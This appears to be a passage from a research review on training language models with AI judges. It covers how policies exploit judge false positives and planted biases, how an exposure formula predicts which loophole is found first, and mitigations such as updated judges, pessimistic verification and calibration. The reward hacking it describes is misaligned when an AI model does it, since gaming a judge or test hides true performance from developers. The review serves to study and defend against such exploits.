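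Both judges mistakenly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each kind hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered more of the errors the judge already made at the start, rather than new kinds.

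Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. When the three stronger models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In a sample of questions, about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the policy could score well with longer answers that contained more errors.

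These studies are less relevant to mathematics problems with short reference answers. A numerical answer leaves little room for partial credit, and the policy has few ways to add misleading text when the judge sees only the extracted answer. Researchers can also check such answers exactly, whereas both studies relied on other language models to estimate the true reward. Within mathematics, the studies are most relevant to proofs and to judging without a reference answer. A judge may wrongly accept a proof that covers only one of two cases for the same reason that it accepts an answer that meets only half a criterion.

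### False positives that policies did not exploit

Some systematic false positives do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the study of incomplete unit tests mentioned earlier, used the tests from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original tests and another with about 105 different tests per problem, using five random seeds for each.

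The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the policies trained on them were 0.20 points less accurate on new problems than the others. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points more accurate to 0.74 points less accurate.

The policies could have learned to exploit these errors. In about 12% of groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the larger test set, so training reinforced only false positives. Zhang's audit found that roughly half of the rewarded false positives were wrong programs, while the rest had other causes, such as faulty tests in the larger set. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not increase the share of rewards that went to false positives. Two other models showed the same pattern.

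This is probably because the errors had no common trigger. A bug that gets past three weak tests on one problem usually earns no reward on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every problem. In the most common case that Zhang examined, the 55 wrong programs were all different. Content-free replies are more like "python", because a judge that accepts one often accepts it on many problems.

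The result gives only limited support for using imperfect rewards. Training with either set of tests improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by less than three points, so the errors had little learning to disrupt. The models were also small, and a more capable one might find a general way to pass weak tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of logic puzzles in which policies found a way to do this. The checker tested only the labels that a policy's rule assigned to a set of examples, and some policies learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule.

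### Which errors a policy finds first

A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces by chance and that the judge then rewards. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. For each type of content-free or manipulative reply, they calculated its exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

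With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven real judges. On its own, the policy wrote such replies in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and it did not exploit the judge in 300 steps of ordinary training. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore fine-tuned it to produce 14 patterns at different rates. In the main experiment, 12 of the 33 runs with these fine-tuned policies ended in exploitation. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance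 rate in only six.

This may explain why policies exploit some judges but not others with known weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues retested the fine-tuned judge that had failed for Huang and colleagues, along with the general model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted the most exposed patterns more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the general model in one.

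All 12 cases occurred on problems that the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rollout in its group to receive a reward, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy one. Developers often train on problems near the limit of a policy's ability to get more signal, but this also makes it easier for the policy to learn exploits.

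A policy's earlier training can make an exploit more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true rewards collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their true rewards only leveled off.

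Outcomes also depend on chance. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. The time policies take to exploit a judge varies too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested judges with eight planted biases. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to find biases that were less closely tied to the task. A single clean run, or a short one, is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

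Fixing the most obvious weakness may not stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns. The policy exploited a different pattern each time, and in three runs it was the one they had predicted from exposure.

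## Can a judge keep up with the policy it trains?

A judge can lose accuracy during training even if the policy never learns to exploit it. The policy improves while the judge usually stays the same, and a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this effect by having 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers.

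On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if the judge accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's index for that solver would be only 0.17. The comparison used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the drop in the rejection rate does not come from the solvers failing on different problems.

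Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong solver might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so every later step looks sound. A better judge does not fully solve this problem. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was only slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter model at filtering out wrong solutions.

Hard problems also cause false negatives. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on a hard problem that answer may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

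Zhou and colleagues compared fixed models and trained no policy, so their figures only suggest what happens as a single policy improves. Wang's training runs are consistent with those figures. The 7B judge accepted more of the policy's wrong answers as training went on, though some of that rise may come from the policy exploiting the judge.

### Training a judge of proofs

One response is to keep training the judge on the policy's newest work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their judge reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, or 0 if it has a fatal error.

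The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. The team then trained the judge by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the mathematicians' score, s′ is the judge's score, and R_format is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

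This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails at its last step and the judge complains about a perfectly good second step, the judge can still give the right score and earn full marks. Mathematicians therefore scored a set of the judge's critiques as well, and the team trained a second judge to predict those scores. The second judge checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, then multiplies the first judge's reward:

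R = R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

A correct score based on an invented fault now gets little or no reward. The critiques' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the second judge supplied both the quality ratings and part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from critiques that satisfy that judge without being better.

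### Rewarding the policy for finding its own mistakes

When the team asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate judge easily found flaws. The policy's reward therefore has a part for the proof and a part for the self-assessment:

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta)

Here s is the judge's score for the proof, s′ is the score the policy gives its own proof, and R_meta is the score for the policy's critique of that proof. The table shows the reward when the critique gets full marks.

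| Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy gets the most reward by repairing a faulty proof before submitting it. If it can't repair the proof, it gets more reward by reporting the fault than by claiming success.

The self-assessment only has to match the judge's score, which may be wrong. If the judge gives full marks to a flawed proof, the policy can get a reward of 1.00 for agreeing but at most 0.76 for correctly giving its proof a 0. The policy then learns to overlook the same flaw.

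### Labeling new proofs without people

As the policy improves, it writes proofs that the judge finds harder to assess. These are useful training examples for the next judge, but they need labels, and mathematicians take longer to find subtle errors in harder proofs. The team automated the work in three steps:

1. The judge writes n separate critiques of the proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the second judge makes m checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
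3. If at least k valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

The method assumes that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It turns a judge that sometimes notices a flaw into one that nearly always does. If a single critique has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent critiques finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. The next judge can then learn to find that flaw in one attempt.

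If the judge misses a flaw in every critique, however many it writes, the proof gets a label of 1 and the next judge is trained to treat the proof as correct. Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

### What the competition results show about the judge

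In the hardest tests, the final model started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 critiques of each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the result.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
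| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) |

The proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for most of the other problems the model identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a judge can train a policy to write valid proofs, and that a unanimous set of 64 verdicts is fairly reliable. But it covers only 24 problems, with one selected proof for each, and doesn't show how often a single verdict was wrong during training.

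The DeepSeekMath-V2 team does not report the judge's false-positive or false-negative rate on human-graded proofs. It also did not train a comparison policy with a fixed judge, so it did not measure the benefit of updating the judge. In a separate test on 91 problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when each model wrote proofs in one attempt. The team's own judge graded that test, which favors DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained on that judge's verdicts.

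### Training one model to solve and judge

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, though for programming and with a different reward. It trained one 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Test cases determined both the reward for solving and the correct labels for judging, so the judge never influenced the reward for a solution.

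The model gives each program in a pair a score from 1 to 10, which the team rescales to a value v between 0 and 1. Each program earns 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and nothing otherwise, where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The judging reward is the average for the two programs. If the model gives a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, the reward is 0.9. If it gives the wrong one 0.4 instead, the reward is 0.45.

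The team introduced the cutoff of 0.2 after an early version of the training collapsed. Without the cutoff, the model learned to score every program near 0.5, which always earned half the reward but did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. DeepSeekMath-V2's score reward also gives at least half credit for a score of 0.5, although its judge evidently learned to do more than give that score every time.

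Training could also collapse because the model wrote the solutions it judged. If both programs in a pair were wrong, the model could earn a high judging reward by writing empty or obviously broken programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong. The team therefore trained judging only on pairs with at least one correct program. A model that both writes and judges solutions can raise its reward by making them easier to judge, a risk that does not arise when the judge is separate and fixed.

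With these remedies, V1 solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems in one attempt than a model trained only to solve, on three programming benchmarks. Both used eight rollouts per problem, but V1 used four of them for judging. Another version of V1 learned to judge from programs that the untrained model had written in advance. It was worse at picking out correct solutions on all three benchmarks, which is direct evidence that a judge benefits from practice on the policy's current work.

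DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026), goes further and lets the policy supply its own reward on tasks that are hard to verify. The earlier V3 used rules for the tasks they could check and a separately trained reward model for the rest, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) explains that V4 replaces that reward model with the policy itself, which judges responses using a rubric.

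This arrangement gives the judge all the policy's new knowledge without extra work, but judging may not improve as fast as solving. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training small models to solve problems barely improved their judging. Outsiders also have little evidence about V4's judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often document such methods only in part, and Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report of whether V4's scores match its actual accuracy.

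### When the policy and the judge share blind spots

If the policy and the judge both treat a false theorem as true, every proof that relies on it can earn a reward. The policy already makes this mistake, so it doesn't need to discover an exploit. On problems where the mistake is common, the judge's Youden's index can be negative, and training then makes the policy worse.

Models with a common origin share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two Qwen judges whose training differed only in the random seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Suppose two judges each misjudge 20% of solutions. Both would misjudge the same solution 4% of the time if their errors were independent, about 8% with a correlation of 0.24, and 10% with a correlation of 0.375. DeepSeekMath-V2's policy starts each round from the judge's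 weights, so the two may share even more errors.

Zhou's Qwen3 models show the possible downside, since they passed more of their own solutions without becoming more accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures when the reward is agreement with the policy's most common answer. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Such training often helps at first, especially on small problem sets, but in a study with larger sets every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse.

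Information from outside the policy can prevent this. One study that Gupta and Joshi cite used the policy's most common answer as the reference only if it passed a formal proof check in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with true reference answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were selected at random. Like the occasional use of a trusted checker, these methods need a source of truth for at least some of the training problems.

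### Retraining the judge on its own mistakes

Developers can also search for a judge's mistakes before the policy finds them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) developed REFORM, a method for discriminative models that score chat replies. It starts with pairs of replies, one good and one bad, and looks for two kinds of mistake.

To find good replies that the reward model scores too low, REFORM uses a model trained to write good replies. That model proposes several likely next words at each point, and REFORM picks the one that lowers the score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find bad replies that score too high, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks words that raise the score. It keeps a new reply only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other reply in its pair. In the experiments, REFORM did this for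 the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, added the corrected pairs to the training data, and retrained the reward model.

The new reward model was more robust on average to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, and kept its accuracy on ordinary replies. But REFORM relies on a model trained to write bad replies actually producing them. A rule checker could confirm that a solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, but for a new proof, someone would first have to determine whether it contains an error, which is the judge's own task.

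A related method has worked during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a team that searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Averaged over ten runs, false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so developers may need to repeat the search and fine-tuning.

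### Combining several verdicts

DeepSeekMath-V2 treats a confirmed fault as more informative than many critiques that find nothing. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler version of this idea by rejecting a proof if any of several checks finds a fault.

Suppose each check finds a particular flaw 30% of the time and wrongly reports a fault in 2% of correct proofs. A majority vote of nine independent checks catches the flaw only 10% of the time, less often than a single check. A pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any check reports a fault, catches the flaw 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹) but accepts only 83% of correct proofs (0.98⁹). In the researchers' tests, majority voting barely changed accuracy, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as they added checks.

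The most efficient version of the method checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds a fault. With GPT-5-mini judging 1,000 olympiad proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

That trade-off could be worthwhile in training. If only ten of 100 sampled proofs are correct, a single check at these rates rewards about nine correct proofs and 31 wrong ones, while the pessimistic rule rewards eight or nine correct ones and 17 wrong ones. But the researchers used the method only to judge and revise proofs, not to train a policy.

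A weak judge could make the rule too strict. The researchers examined 20 proofs that Qwen3-30B-A3B had rejected but human graders had marked correct, and 18 of the objections were nonsense. For GPT-5, only two of 20 objections were nonsense. Nine identified serious errors that the human graders had missed, and the other nine were minor. With a strong judge, the rule therefore rejects fewer correct proofs than the measured false negatives suggest.

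The rule can't catch a flaw that every check misses, and adding different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

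Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to n = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

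Better ways to weight the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The test used language questions on which people often disagree, so the correlation could differ for proofs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found more independence in another panel, where ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Neither study used a panel's verdicts as a reward.

### Calibrating the judge's confidence

A judge that makes mistakes could still indicate how uncertain each verdict is. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Uncertain verdicts would then have less influence on training than confident ones.

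Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with a 26-billion-parameter judge from FuturixAI, the company they work for. It has an added layer that outputs a probability for each possible verdict, so it writes no critique and resembles a discriminative model. They ask whether the final answer is correct, without supplying the reference answer, and list the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders to cancel any preference for the first. They then adjust the average probability p:

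r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result back into a probability. They chose a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to fit 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then kept both values fixed. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with this reward and with several controls. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so uncertain scores still have a smaller effect. The table shows results on MATH500 (called MATH-500 in other studies).

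| Source of reward | Accuracy per attempt (%) | Solved at least once in four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 |

The random-reward control rules out a known problem with Qwen models, that any training would have produced the gain. The calibrated judge also matched the answer key to within the test's uncertainty. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign of reward hacking.

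The experiment does not show that calibration caused the improvement. The ordinary judge, whose score came from its next-word probabilities, received the same adjustment as the new judge, and the experiment included no policy trained with an unadjusted judge. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could also be chance, because each reward was tested in only one run. On the policy's own answers, the ordinary judge's probabilities were off by 0.141 on average and the new judge's by 0.074.

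The run was also an easy test of whether a judge can keep up with the policy, because the judge was about 15 times as large and the policy improved by less than five points.

The judge's calibration began to fail on harder problems. A second experiment used 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, but only 17% of the answers were correct. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

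In this experiment, an answer could also earn partial credit for the steps before its first error:

reward = r + (1 − r) · 0.5 · progress

where progress is the expected share of the steps that come before the error. An answer with r = 0.2 and a progress score of 0.6 earns 0.44. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, whereas the answer key separates them by a full point. The partial credit was more useful when the answer key decided which answers were correct and the judge scored only the failed ones. That policy reached 75.7%, though its lead over the answer key alone was also within the uncertainty.

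The overconfidence arose because the researchers had fitted the adjustment to answers of which 36% were correct, but only 17% of the new answers were. If nothing else changes, a score of 0.5 should fall to about 0.27. The share of correct answers also changes as a policy improves, so developers would have to repeat the adjustment during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest doing this with about 100 newly labeled hard answers. In their test, 100 labels reduced the judge's calibration error on programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090, but they have not yet tested the method in reinforcement learning.

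Even a well-calibrated judge can be open to exploitation, because calibration, like accuracy, is an average that a rare trigger hardly affects.
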